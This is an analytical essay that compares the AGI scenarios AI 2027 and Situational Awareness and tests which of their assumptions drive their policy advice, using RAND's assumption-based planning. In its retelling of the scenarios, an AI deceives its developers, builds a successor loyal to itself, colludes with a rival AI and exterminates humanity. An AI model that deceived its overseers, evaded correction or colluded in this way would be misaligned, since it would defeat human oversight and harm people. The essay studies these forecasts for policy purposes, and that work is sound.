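# Which assumptions drive the policy conclusions of AGI scenarios such as AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

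## The two narratives and the policies drawn from them

An AGI scenario is a detailed story about how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people now do, might arrive and how companies and governments would respond. Two of these stories have been read well beyond the AI industry. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) forecast machines smarter than people by the end of the decade and a wartime-style American effort to build and control them. Ten months later, in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) covered much the same ground as a story with two endings, one in which the machines kill everybody. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

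Readers of AI 2027 and Situational Awareness draw policy conclusions from them, as do the people who wrote them. A forecast alone does not settle what governments should do, so these conclusions also depend on assumptions about dates, speeds, technical difficulty and foreign rivals. Some of these assumptions affect the advice far more than others, and identifying them first requires knowing what happens in each scenario and who recommends what.

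### The basic concepts

Kannegieter (2024), reviewing Aschenbrenner's essays for Lawfare, used a common definition of AGI as AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Aschenbrenner uses a more specific definition in Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, where he means a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He picks that job because a system that can do AI research can help build its successors, and he expects them to automate whatever the first version could not.

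The next stage is superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Takeoff speed is the time AI takes to get from automating AI research (or just the coding part of it) to superintelligence. The two can vary independently. Someone might expect automated researchers next year and superintelligence twenty years after that, or automated researchers in twenty years and superintelligence six months later.

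Alignment means getting an AI system to have the goals its developers intend. In Situational Awareness (*IIIc. Superalignment*), Aschenbrenner gives an example of how it could fail. Suppose a company trains a capable model by trial and error to run a business and make money. Fraud and deception sometimes make money, so the training may reinforce them. If the model's work has become too complicated for people to check, nobody will notice the fraud and deception and penalise them.

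A lead is how many months one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival. A decisive advantage is enough power to overcome all rivals. Much of the policy argument depends on whether a small lead in AI can turn into a decisive advantage.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than its makers. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says it was for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company considered a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He then started an investment fund focused on AGI and published the *Situational Awareness* essays alongside it, so he has a financial stake in the forecast as well as a reputational one. The essays total 165 pages and about 50,000 words, according to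 Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from trends in AI progress, which he measures in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train the best models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year. Better algorithms, which get more out of the same hardware, add about another half. He calls the combined measure effective compute, and it grows roughly tenfold a year. Effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models released four years apart. He compares GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's and GPT-4's to a smart high-schooler's. He expects effective compute to rise by another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5.

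He also counts gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as letting it reason step by step before it answers or giving it a computer to use. He estimated that the models of 2024 could think coherently for the equivalent of a few minutes of human work, and that a model able to keep going for the equivalent of months would behave more like a colleague than a chatbot. He combines the three kinds of gains to project AGI by 2027, but says the error bars are large. The labs were running out of internet text to train on, and progress could stall if nobody found a way around that.

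In the next step, which Situational Awareness sets out in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the AI does the research. Aschenbrenner estimates that by 2027 the industry would own enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, where a leading lab now has a few hundred. He claims this would make research about ten times faster, not a million, because the automated researchers would have to share a limited stock of chips for their experiments. At the usual rate of half an order of magnitude a year, a tenfold speedup would produce 5 orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in a single year. That would be another jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from systems already as good as expert researchers. He calls this the intelligence explosion. He allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate and might delay it by a couple of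 years, which would still put superintelligence before the end of the decade.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the technological gap in the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition with weapons some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground campaign and lost 292 people. If AI compresses a century of military invention into less than a decade, a lead of a year or two would create the same kind of gap, and in a fast enough takeoff a lead of months might be enough. He thinks China can compete because it builds power stations much faster than the United States does and can steal the rest of what it needs. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model.

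In *IV. The Project*, Situational Awareness predicts that the American government will be running the effort to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. This would not necessarily mean nationalisation, but something more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Situational Awareness argues that private companies cannot keep out Chinese spies, that no chief executive should personally command the most powerful weapon in the world, and that companies in commercial competition will not slow down at the dangerous moments.

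Aschenbrenner does not always make clear whether he is predicting or advising. He writes that his main claim about The Project is "not normative, but descriptive", yet in the same chapter he calls it the only sane option and argues that if a government project is inevitable, it had better start early. His advice rests on his prediction. A critic can challenge this argument without disputing the technology forecast, as *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* does. It grants that the investment will come, that it will produce AGI and that AGI will matter enormously to military competition, but rejects the conclusion that the security services will take over.

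In its final chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, Situational Awareness sets out a position called "AGI Realism", which holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that it must not botch the job. The position calls for securing the labs at once, building the great data centres on American soil, forming an alliance of democracies, and gaining a lead over China of perhaps two years. The United States might use part of that lead to pause for six months during the intelligence explosion and make sure the systems are safe, which a two-month lead would not allow. Situational Awareness rejects an indefinite pause. It also rejects an early arms-control treaty, on the ground that either side could break out of it and win. It proposes a bargain with China later, once it is clear that the United States will win, offering non-interference and a share of the peaceful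 benefits if China accepts limits.

### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo also left OpenAI in 2024. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had written a shorter forecast that predicted models that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, to produce the sequel, AI 2027. His co-writers were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an outstanding record in competitions; Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy advisory organisation; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student specialising in AI hardware; and Alexander, who rewrote the draft to make it readable.

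The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking at each point what would come next. When they reached the end, they discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They aimed for predictive accuracy, and they were concrete so that others could later check who had been right. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (episode 50, 2026) that being concrete had a drawback, because vague statements are more likely to come true, and that the team wanted the most plausible story it could tell at that level of detail. The year in the title was also the one they considered most likely. Their median dates for AGI were somewhat later when they published, and they have revised their forecasts since.

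*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, because it wants to win "twin arms races" against its American rivals and China. In 2026 the Chinese government, short of chips, gathers those it has in one enormous data centre. The site holds about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. In its plot summary, the AI Futures Project says this matches a single top American lab. In 2027 OpenBrain automates coding and then most of its research, while its human staff watch AI systems improve AI. China, falling behind in software, steals the weights of OpenBrain's model.

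Meanwhile OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, has developed goals that its makers did not intend. Researchers find evidence that it has been lying to them, the news leaks, and the public is furious. A small committee of company leaders and government officials must vote on whether to keep using Agent-4 or to slow down and reassess, and the story splits at this vote.

In the "race" ending, the committee presses on because it fears that China is only months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and the government gives that successor more and more responsibility. The American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other at the expense of both populations. A robot economy spreads across the planet. By 2030 the AIs no longer need people and kill nearly all of them with biological weapons.

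In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* recounts that OpenBrain confirms Agent-4 is misaligned, shuts it down, and rebuilds with models whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence still arrives a little later, but this time it obeys the committee. By then China has its own weaker, misaligned superintelligence, and the American side makes a deal with it.

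The name "slowdown" is misleading for this second ending, in which the good outcome comes from something closer to a cautiously managed national project than to a treaty. The vote takes place inside one American company and its government partners, and China agrees to nothing beforehand. Washington also puts the computing power of the rival American labs under OpenBrain's control. The AI Futures Project arrived at the race ending by forecasting. It explains in a footnote that it wrote the second ending by steering towards a good outcome from a difficult starting position, and that this was harder to write.

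Kokotajlo and colleagues state that the AI 2027 scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they hope it does not come true. Its policy content therefore has to come either from what they have urged in their own names or from what readers concluded from it.

*SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, complains that people broadly received the story as a recommendation, and as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. Its evidence is an interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the American government could bring about a pause if the danger called for one. Vance, who had read the scenario, was unsure and worried that China would carry on while America stopped. One interview is thin evidence about readers in general, but this reader was the vice president, and the committee in the race ending acts on the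 same argument.

In July 2026, several people from the AI Futures Project, including Kokotajlo and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, instead published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified agreement between the United States and China. Axios reported that the plan would also force more transparency from AI labs and spread power across more companies and countries.

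### Four policies

Four proposals come up again and again in the debate over these texts, and each needs a fixed meaning.

The AI Futures Project supports transparency measures: required disclosure by AI developers, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and enough expertise inside government to track what AI can do. Aschenbrenner largely dismisses this kind of policy. He thinks regulation may suit a world where AI develops slowly, but he calls licensing schemes and safety standards a category error in the world he expects. His secrecy rules would also limit what the public could learn, though a government running the labs would presumably know a lot about them.

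Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand is lab security, which means protecting model weights and research secrets against theft by states. In the security chapter of Situational Awareness, he calls it "maybe even the single most important thing" to do now. Google DeepMind, probably the best-protected lab, placed itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4, where level 4 gives some chance of stopping the most capable states. In 2024, Aschenbrenner worried about research secrets even more than weights. He thought labs were already developing the key ideas behind AGI, in offices where a visitor could read them through the window, and that these ideas would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. AI 2027 makes no recommendation on lab security, but in its scenario China stays close enough to frighten the committee because it stole OpenBrain's model, so a reader could easily conclude that labs need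 better security.

A national project is a government-led effort to reach superintelligence before rivals do. Aschenbrenner supports one and links it to security. A specialist told him that even an all-out private effort would probably fail to keep model weights from China if stealing them became Beijing's top priority, and that reducing the risk to single digits would more or less require a government project. The AI Futures Project wants to spread power across companies and countries, which is at odds with a national project, but its own hopeful ending depends on concentrating power.

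The AI Futures Project's 2026 plan centres on a negotiated slowdown, which is a verified agreement, chiefly between the United States and China, to delay superintelligence. Aschenbrenner considered a safety treaty and wrote that it "seems fanciful to me". He does want a deal, but one made after one side has in effect won, to keep others from catching up.

### The same dates, opposite advice

The two forecasts agree on many points. Both predict that AI research will be automated around 2027 and that superintelligence will follow within about a year of full automation, although Aschenbrenner leaves more room for delay. In both, China steals or is about to steal the crucial files, private companies are not equipped to handle the situation, and nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence. Aschenbrenner also fears a race in which neither side dares to stop, and his description of the danger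 of a two-month lead closely resembles the race ending of *AI 2027*.

Aschenbrenner says the United States should win first and negotiate afterwards, while Kokotajlo and Larsen want a deal before anyone has superintelligence. He would also combine the labs into one effort, whereas they want to keep power dispersed. Part of the disagreement comes from what each side fears most. In a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observed that Aschenbrenner worries about both rogue AIs and dictators with obedient ones, but much more about the dictators. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, centers on an AI that deceives its makers, and they think alignment is harder than Aschenbrenner does.

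The predicted date of AGI, which gave AI 2027 its title and has been the subject of most of the public argument, therefore cannot explain why the two sets of advice differ. Both may still depend on it. A crash programme and an emergency treaty make sense only in an emergency, and if AGI were forty years away, hardly anyone would be calling for either today.

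## How to tell a supporting assumption from an illustration

To find out whether the case for a crash programme or a treaty depends on AGI arriving soon, a reader has to change the arrival date and check whether the recommendation still follows. The same test applies to every other detail in the two scenarios. RAND, an American think tank, began developing a method for this kind of checking in the late 1980s, and the phrase "load-bearing assumption" comes from that method.

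### Assumption-Based Planning

The US Army wanted a fighting doctrine for a period up to 30 years ahead. Its planners had been extrapolating current trends to a likely future and planning for that. In 1987 two RAND researchers, James Dewar and Morlie Levin, started developing an alternative, according to Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). Two years later the Berlin Wall fell, and the Army could no longer be confident about even the next few years. An earlier report with the same title (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) set out the method in five steps.

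Assumption-based planning (ABP) starts from an existing plan and identifies the assumptions it depends on. It deliberately leaves out the most likely future because, as Dewar (2002) explains in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, a world in which every assumption holds distracts people thinking about uncertainty more than it helps them. *AI 2027* takes almost the opposite approach and aims for the most plausible story. Writing such a story is fine, but a reader who chooses a policy to suit it is planning for a single future, which is the habit Dewar wanted to break.

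The first step is to identify the assumptions, which Dewar and colleagues define as assertions about the future that underlie a plan. They deliberately left truth out of the definition because organisations tend to treat their firmest judgements as facts. A planner takes each thing the organisation intends to do and asks what sort of world would make it the right choice. Real choices reveal more than aspirations. An army that stresses attack over defence must believe something about the world that favours attacking, but an army's wish for good soldiers reveals little because every army has it. The RAND team found 23 assumptions in the Army's draft doctrine, eight of them unstated.

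The second step picks out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In the 1993 report, an assumption is "important" if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. The Army's doctrine was based on the assumption that it would fight alongside other countries' forces. The Army had spent a lot of money preparing for joint operations with allies, but its doctrine would stay the same if it fought alone, so the assumption is unimportant by this definition. The Army also assumed that American long-range weapons would work. If they did not, the doctrine would be seriously undermined, so that assumption is important.

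Dewar later renamed the important assumptions "load-bearing" and described them as the ones a plan's success rests on most heavily. The older wording is easier to apply to AI policy because we can work out whether someone would still recommend a national project or a treaty without a given assumption, even though nobody knows whether either would succeed.

An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. Every assumption is vulnerable over an unlimited period, so the planner has to set a time horizon first. The RAND team wanted experts to consider what could happen, not just what probably would, and to avoid extrapolating from the news. It asked them to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and had to guess the Army's role in the new world. Before guessing, they could ask ten yes-or-no questions. Fourteen people finished the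 exercise, and their questions showed which changes in the world they thought would matter to the Army.

The third step is to set signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption getting weaker or stronger. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues give the example of the oil company Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic. The investment made sense only if gas prices stayed high, and they might collapse if Western Europe lifted its informal 35 per cent limit on the Soviet share of its market. Shell's planners thought that lifting the limit would require a political opening in Moscow, so they listed people who might lead one, including Mikhail Gorbachev.

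*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests signposts for AI too, including AI that can complete multiweek software projects by itself and AI that does more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is a long way off. Outsiders can test for the first, but only the labs know how much of their research they have automated, so a government that wants to use the second signpost needs transparency measures.

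The fourth step produces shaping actions, which try to control whether an assumption holds, and the fifth produces hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Dewar explains the difference with a plan to take someone out to dinner in an unreliable car. Repairing the car beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. If a plan depends on an American lead in AI, lab security is a shaping action, because it stops China from closing the gap by theft. Preparing a channel for talks with Beijing, in case the lead disappears anyway, would be a hedging action.

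A hedge can provoke the outcome it is meant to guard against. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, where the right thing to do is stand still and look fierce, and backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. Opening treaty talks early as insurance would create the same problem for a government trying to convince China that it cannot win the AGI race.

For the hedging step, Dewar and colleagues recommend writing a scenario about a fictional world in which one assumption has failed, with enough detail to make the failure vivid, and then planning for that world. They built four such worlds for the Army. In one, the United Nations had taken over most peacekeeping and the Army had little to do abroad, so the officers at the workshop redesigned the Army around domestic work. Such a scenario starts from the failure of a known assumption, so it is obvious which part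 of the plan it tests. *AI 2027* is not attached to any plan, so its readers have to work out for themselves what it tests.

### Load-bearing or vulnerable, both or neither

The policy conclusions in AI 2027 and Situational Awareness depend on some assumptions that could plausibly prove false by the end of the decade and on others that probably won't. The assumptions that the conclusions don't depend on also include both kinds.

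Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and negotiate afterwards needs the United States to be ahead of China. If the two were level, the United States would have no lead to use up on a six-month pause and could not offer a bargain from a position of strength. The lead is therefore a supporting assumption, and it is vulnerable because a single theft could wipe out much of it.

The case for guarding model weights assumes that anyone who copies the file has a working model. If a stolen copy were useless, labs could spend the money for guarding weights on something else. This assumption is load-bearing too, but it is hard to think of an outside event that would make it false before 2030. Engineers might make a model run only on its owner's chips, but that would be a security measure and so part of the plan.

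In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs kill people with biological weapons. This could be wrong for many reasons, including better defences against disease or an AI that prefers another method. Lifland told AXRP that the team considers the result overdetermined once misaligned AIs are running everything, and that the weapon is just the mechanism the team chose. None of the four policies would change if the AIs used something else, so the assumption is vulnerable but not load-bearing. The choice of weapon would matter a great deal to someone deciding how much vaccine to stockpile.

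When Aschenbrenner compares his national project with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, he assumes that both companies will still be making weapons in 2028. They almost certainly will, so the assumption is not vulnerable. It is not load-bearing either, because if it turned out to be false, he could replace the comparison without changing his plan.

### The substitution test

Under the 1993 definition, an assumption is important if negating it would change the plan, so the definition is nearly a test already. But a negation can be too vague to use. "AGI does not arrive in 2027" is true whether AGI arrives in 2028 or never, and those two futures may call for very different policies.

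The substitution test replaces one assumption with a specific, plausible alternative, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the recommended policy changes. If it does, the assumption supports that policy. If no plausible alternative would change any of the recommendations, the assumption is an illustration. The equivalent of a supporting assumption in an argument between people is a crux, a claim that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about it.

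In *AI 2027*, China steals OpenBrain's model. If Chinese researchers had instead caught up through their own work and ended up the same few months behind, the American committee would still have a close rival and evidence that its own AI is lying. The arguments for racing on and for a negotiated slowdown would not change. The argument for lab security would be much weaker, because better security would not have kept China back. The theft is therefore a supporting assumption for lab security, but it makes no difference to the choice between racing and slowing down. So it is not very useful to ask which parts of a scenario matter without saying which policy they are supposed to support.

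Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, proposes a similar rule in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, his reply to a detailed criticism of *AI 2027*'s forecasting model by a physicist who writes as Titotal. Mowshowitz argued that forecasters have to justify modelling decisions "if and only if those decisions matter to the outcome". Titotal had objected that the team guessed arbitrarily at the highest possible score on a test of AI research skill. Mowshowitz answered that any maximum above the human level gives much the same forecast, so the guess needs no defence. He accepted some of the other criticisms, but thought that they changed when things would happen and not the fundamental findings.

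This is a good rule, but Mowshowitz applied it to the forecast, and the substitution test applies it to the policy. An error might move the predicted date by two years, which matters to a forecaster, without changing any recommendation. Mowshowitz thinks even a single year can matter, calling 2028 "very different from 2029", but whether that difference is enough to change a policy depends on the policy.

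### Where the test can mislead

Testing assumptions one at a time misses how they interact. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if takeoff is fast enough. The same lead probably would not be decisive if takeoff lasted ten years. The result of testing the size of the lead therefore depends on how fast a takeoff the test assumes.

A policy may also have several independent reasons behind it. Aschenbrenner's case for a national project has three: foreign spies, the power of a single chief executive, and commercial pressure not to slow down. If the labs became secure, he could still recommend the project for the other two reasons, so security would not count as a supporting assumption under the test. Neither would the other two reasons when tested one at a time, though the project would have no support if all three failed together.

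Dewar and colleagues at RAND recognised this problem and mostly accepted it. M vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2^M − 1 combinations, or 15 for four assumptions and 1,023 for ten. They thought that examining every combination would paralyse planners, so they recommended testing each assumption alone and examining a combination only when there is a clear reason to expect something special from it. The AI debate has four main assumptions, so 15 combinations are manageable, and the link between takeoff and the lead is a clear enough reason to examine some of the pairs.

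The test also works only on assumptions that someone has noticed. Dewar recalls that the Army's 1987 doctrine rested on the unstated assumption that America would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. Once the RAND team pointed this out, the Army changed the doctrine to address it. He suggests showing outsiders a list headed "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", because someone new to the plan will often add an obvious one that was missed.

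Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), lists five core assumptions, with the evidence for each and its consequences for the plan. The first is that developers will keep building frontier AI within the current paradigm. The others are that AI will not stop improving at the human level, that nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, that automated research could speed up progress, and that there will be no large sudden jumps in ability without a matching jump in computing power or research effort. The timing assumption makes uncertainty a premise, so a plan built on it should work for a wide range of arrival dates. Anyone who takes a policy from *AI 2027* has to list the assumptions behind it themselves, along with their evidence and consequences.

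Vague policies are another difficulty. The RAND team tried its method on an Army wish list of new equipment, ranked by priority but with no limit on cost. It learned very little, because the list covered almost anything that might happen. Dewar and colleagues concluded that a plan's important assumptions become clear only after its makers have had to give something up. Likewise, "more transparency" or "better security" holds up under nearly any substituted assumption if nobody has to give anything up for it. A rule that makes labs publish information useful to foreign rivals, or a security regime that slows research by a quarter, depends on assumptions that people can dispute.

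Finally, a substitution can change how urgent a policy is without changing which policy is best. Dewar and colleagues decide when to act by asking how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning there would be, and how long the response would take. If there is time to respond after the warning, the organisation can wait. Suppose a lab needs three years to secure itself against foreign intelligence services, and the signs of dangerous AI appear one year before it arrives. The lab then has to begin two years before the signs appear. If dangerous AI arrives five years later than expected, lab security may still be the right policy, but the lab has five more years in which to start. A yes-or-no test of whether the policy changes would miss this delay, which matters to a minister allocating a budget, so it is better to record changes in urgency separately from changes in policy.

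### How the AI 2027 team sorted its own material

*AI 2027* explains which of its parts are meant seriously and where the parts came from. These explanations are helpful, but they do not replace a substitution test.

Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that the team tried to write what it thought most likely at the high level, which for him meant the timeline, the AIs' misalignment and the government's involvement. The team then filled in finer details that it knew were improbable. For example, he recalled giving the AIs' particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. Any other specific guess would also have been improbable.

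Some of the surprising events in *AI 2027* are there because the team expected surprises in general. Choosing the most likely event at every point would have made the story too uneventful. Lifland gives the example of a 3 per cent chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any given month, most likely nothing extraordinary will happen, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52 per cent. He thought the scenario probably included too few surprises, though he recognised that each one gives critics something to attack. Disproving one of these events does little to weaken the scenario, because the team never expected that particular event to happen.

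The team also published five research supplements with the scenario, and readers disagreed about what these had contributed. In 2025, during the argument over Titotal's critique, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he thought the scenario itself was the important thing. In his view, the published timelines model had little to do with why anyone on the team held their beliefs. He saw it as more like a rough calculation in a blog post, which a writer does to check that an idea is not crazy, and he wondered whether the project would have been better off without the supplements. Another participant went further and said that the models had not generated the story in any meaningful sense. She added that this had greatly surprised most of the people outside AI research she had discussed it with.

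Kokotajlo rejected the stronger claim. He talked to Lifland, and the two tried to reconstruct what had happened. They had worked on the story and the research in parallel for months, editing both as their views changed. The supplements had played different parts:

| Supplement | Contribution to the story, as Kokotajlo remembered it |
|---|---|
| Computing power | The team had a first version in early 2024 and imported the results directly, then did the same with later versions |
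| AI goals | Early versions were largely responsible for the goals the AIs have |
| Security | Somewhere between a check and a direct input: it confirmed that theft of the weights was likely and informed decisions about cyberattacks |
| Timelines | The year came from Kokotajlo's own median, which drew partly on a crude forerunner of the model; the published version was mostly a check |
| Takeoff | It informed the choice of milestones and how much AI speeds up research at each one; otherwise it was mostly a check |

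Kokotajlo concluded that Habryka was partly right but had undersold the research. The timelines work changed some minds and, together with other evidence, moved Kokotajlo's median to 2028 before publication, although the team didn't change the story's timeline. Lifland gave much the same account to AXRP a year later. He added that some forecasts had more influence than others for a practical reason. The team could adjust the computing figures fairly easily, but making takeoff twice as fast or slow would have meant rewriting a large part of the story.

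All of this comes from the memories of people defending their own work. Kokotajlo and Lifland were unsure how much an early takeoff model had changed the story, and their two accounts are not independent. But the account is not especially flattering, since a team that wanted to impress people would have said that it built the models first and based the scenario on their results. Lifland also conceded that the timelines supplement should perhaps have warned readers more prominently how much it relied on judgement, and estimated that the timelines model took about 5 per cent as much effort as the scenario.

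A trend and a well-informed person's intuition are different kinds of evidence, so anyone judging the forecast needs to know which one produced the date. Several participants in the debate felt that the presentation had led readers to expect a trend. But how a text was written does not show which parts of it support a policy. The computing forecasts went straight into *AI 2027*, yet Lifland says the team could change those numbers a little without changing much else. The published takeoff model had less effect on the writing, but takeoff speed might still determine whether a government has time to negotiate.

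Critics who show that AI 2027's timelines model is bad have not refuted a policy that would be right for any AGI arrival date in the next 15 years. Defenders of a policy that depends on AGI arriving by 2028 still have to justify that date, even if the model was only a check. If the model doesn't support the date, they have to rely on Kokotajlo's judgement or some other evidence.

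## What the arrival date decides

Before *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2028, and the team considered moving the whole story a year later but decided not to. Kokotajlo later explained that a rewrite would have taken a long time and that the new date "didn't really change any of the implications". He added that they would have rewritten the scenario if the modelling had convinced them that 2027 was no longer plausible.

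A one-year delay in AGI's arrival does not seem to change the policy conclusions. If OpenBrain, the fictional lab in AI 2027, automates its research in 2028 instead, its oversight committee still has an AI that lies to it, a rival a few months behind, and the same reasons to stop or press on. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, so a year's delay falls within his range. The delay only gives the labs and the government one more year to prepare.

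Kokotajlo thinks the implications depend on a real chance that AGI arrives as early as 2027, not on 2027 being the date anyone expects.

### The most likely year and the median

The median is the date by which a forecaster sees a 50 per cent chance that AGI has arrived. The mode is the most likely year. The two differ when delays can be much longer than speedups, as is usually the case in AI forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Lifland gave fully automated coding a 10 per cent chance of arriving by June 2027, 50 per cent by January 2030 and 90 per cent by October 2070. His 90 per cent date is about forty years after his median, while his 10 per cent date is about two and a half years before it.

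Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained the gap in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, soon after the scenario came out. A war over Taiwan or a strict new law can delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up. *AI 2027* leaves out most such interruptions, so Harms predicted that people would look back on it as too fast.

At launch, Alexander told readers of Astral Codex Ten to think of AI 2027 as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly. He also admitted that the team had kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. His description still allows 2027 to be the most likely year, because even the most likely year can have an 80 per cent chance of being too early.

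The first footnote in *AI 2027* reads "our median AGI arrival date is somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts", as Kokotajlo pointed out in a discussion collected in Mowshowitz's *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, but it doesn't include Kokotajlo's own median. By November 2025 he was telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, objected that if the team called its work AI 2027 and within months expected 2030 instead, it should change the name or at least publish a more prominent correction than a footnote.

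The team answered that it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. On 22 November Kokotajlo and colleagues added a paragraph to the scenario's opening page, saying that nobody knows exactly when AGI will come and that 2027 had been their most likely year. Several newspapers still reported a retreat in January 2026, among them the Irish Examiner, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that reporters had exaggerated the change by comparing its old most likely year with its new medians, but conceded that it had not published the old medians very prominently.

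Krishnan was right about the name, because a reader who takes the message to be "disaster in 2027" will reasonably drop the policy along with the date. But Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two years, from 2028 to 2030, which doesn't refute anything that depended only on AGI possibly coming soon. If the scenario had been renamed AI 2030, the new name would have been out of date within a year, because by November 2026 the team expected AI to take over AI research in 2027 after all.

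### Whether 2027 was plausible

The published support for 2027 included a timelines model, which Titotal's June 2025 critique was mostly about. The timelines model's simpler method started from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before an AI system's success rate drops below 80 per cent. The AI 2027 team extended the trend in these estimates to the task length that it thought would imply a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding the best engineer at a leading lab can do, much faster and more cheaply.

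The forecasters gave a bit under half their weight to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the task length takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first doubling, from 15 minutes to 30, takes 4.5 months. The second takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

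The curve reaches tasks of infinite length in less than four years, regardless of the length it starts from or the length a superhuman coder requires. When one reader changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026.

Titotal also objected that several quite different curves fit METR's past measurements but give very different forecasts. The model reproduced the past poorly when Titotal ran it backwards.

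In their *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted titotal's point about the many curves and traced most of the model's problem with past data to a bug in their code. They paid titotal $500. They kept the superexponential shape and thought they should have given it more weight. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has no upper limit on the length of task it can finish, and a trend can reach infinity in a finite time only if it grows faster than exponentially. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some such curve eventually, but it doesn't justify choosing 10 per cent per doubling, starting now. Lifland conceded that the particular function was fairly arbitrary.

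Fixing the bug moved the median for a superhuman coder by nine months. Together, all the corrections from Titotal, the team and a second critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 on Lifland's settings. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30. Lifland estimated that someone who rejected the superexponential curve but accepted the rest of the model would still get a chance of more than 10 per cent.

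Whether the drop from 55 to 30 per cent matters depends on the policy. Suppose that preparing now costs C, that being caught unprepared costs L, and that the preparations would work. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of an early arrival is greater than C/L, and the correction changes the decision only if C is between 30 and 55 per cent of L. Audits and whistleblower protection cost a tiny fraction of what a hostile superintelligence could destroy, so even a 10 per cent chance would justify them. A national project costs trillions and could push China into a faster race, so it needs a higher probability. (Anyone who counts human extinction as the loss will find that every policy passes. For them the question is whether the policy would work, or would make things worse, and the date alone can't tell them.)

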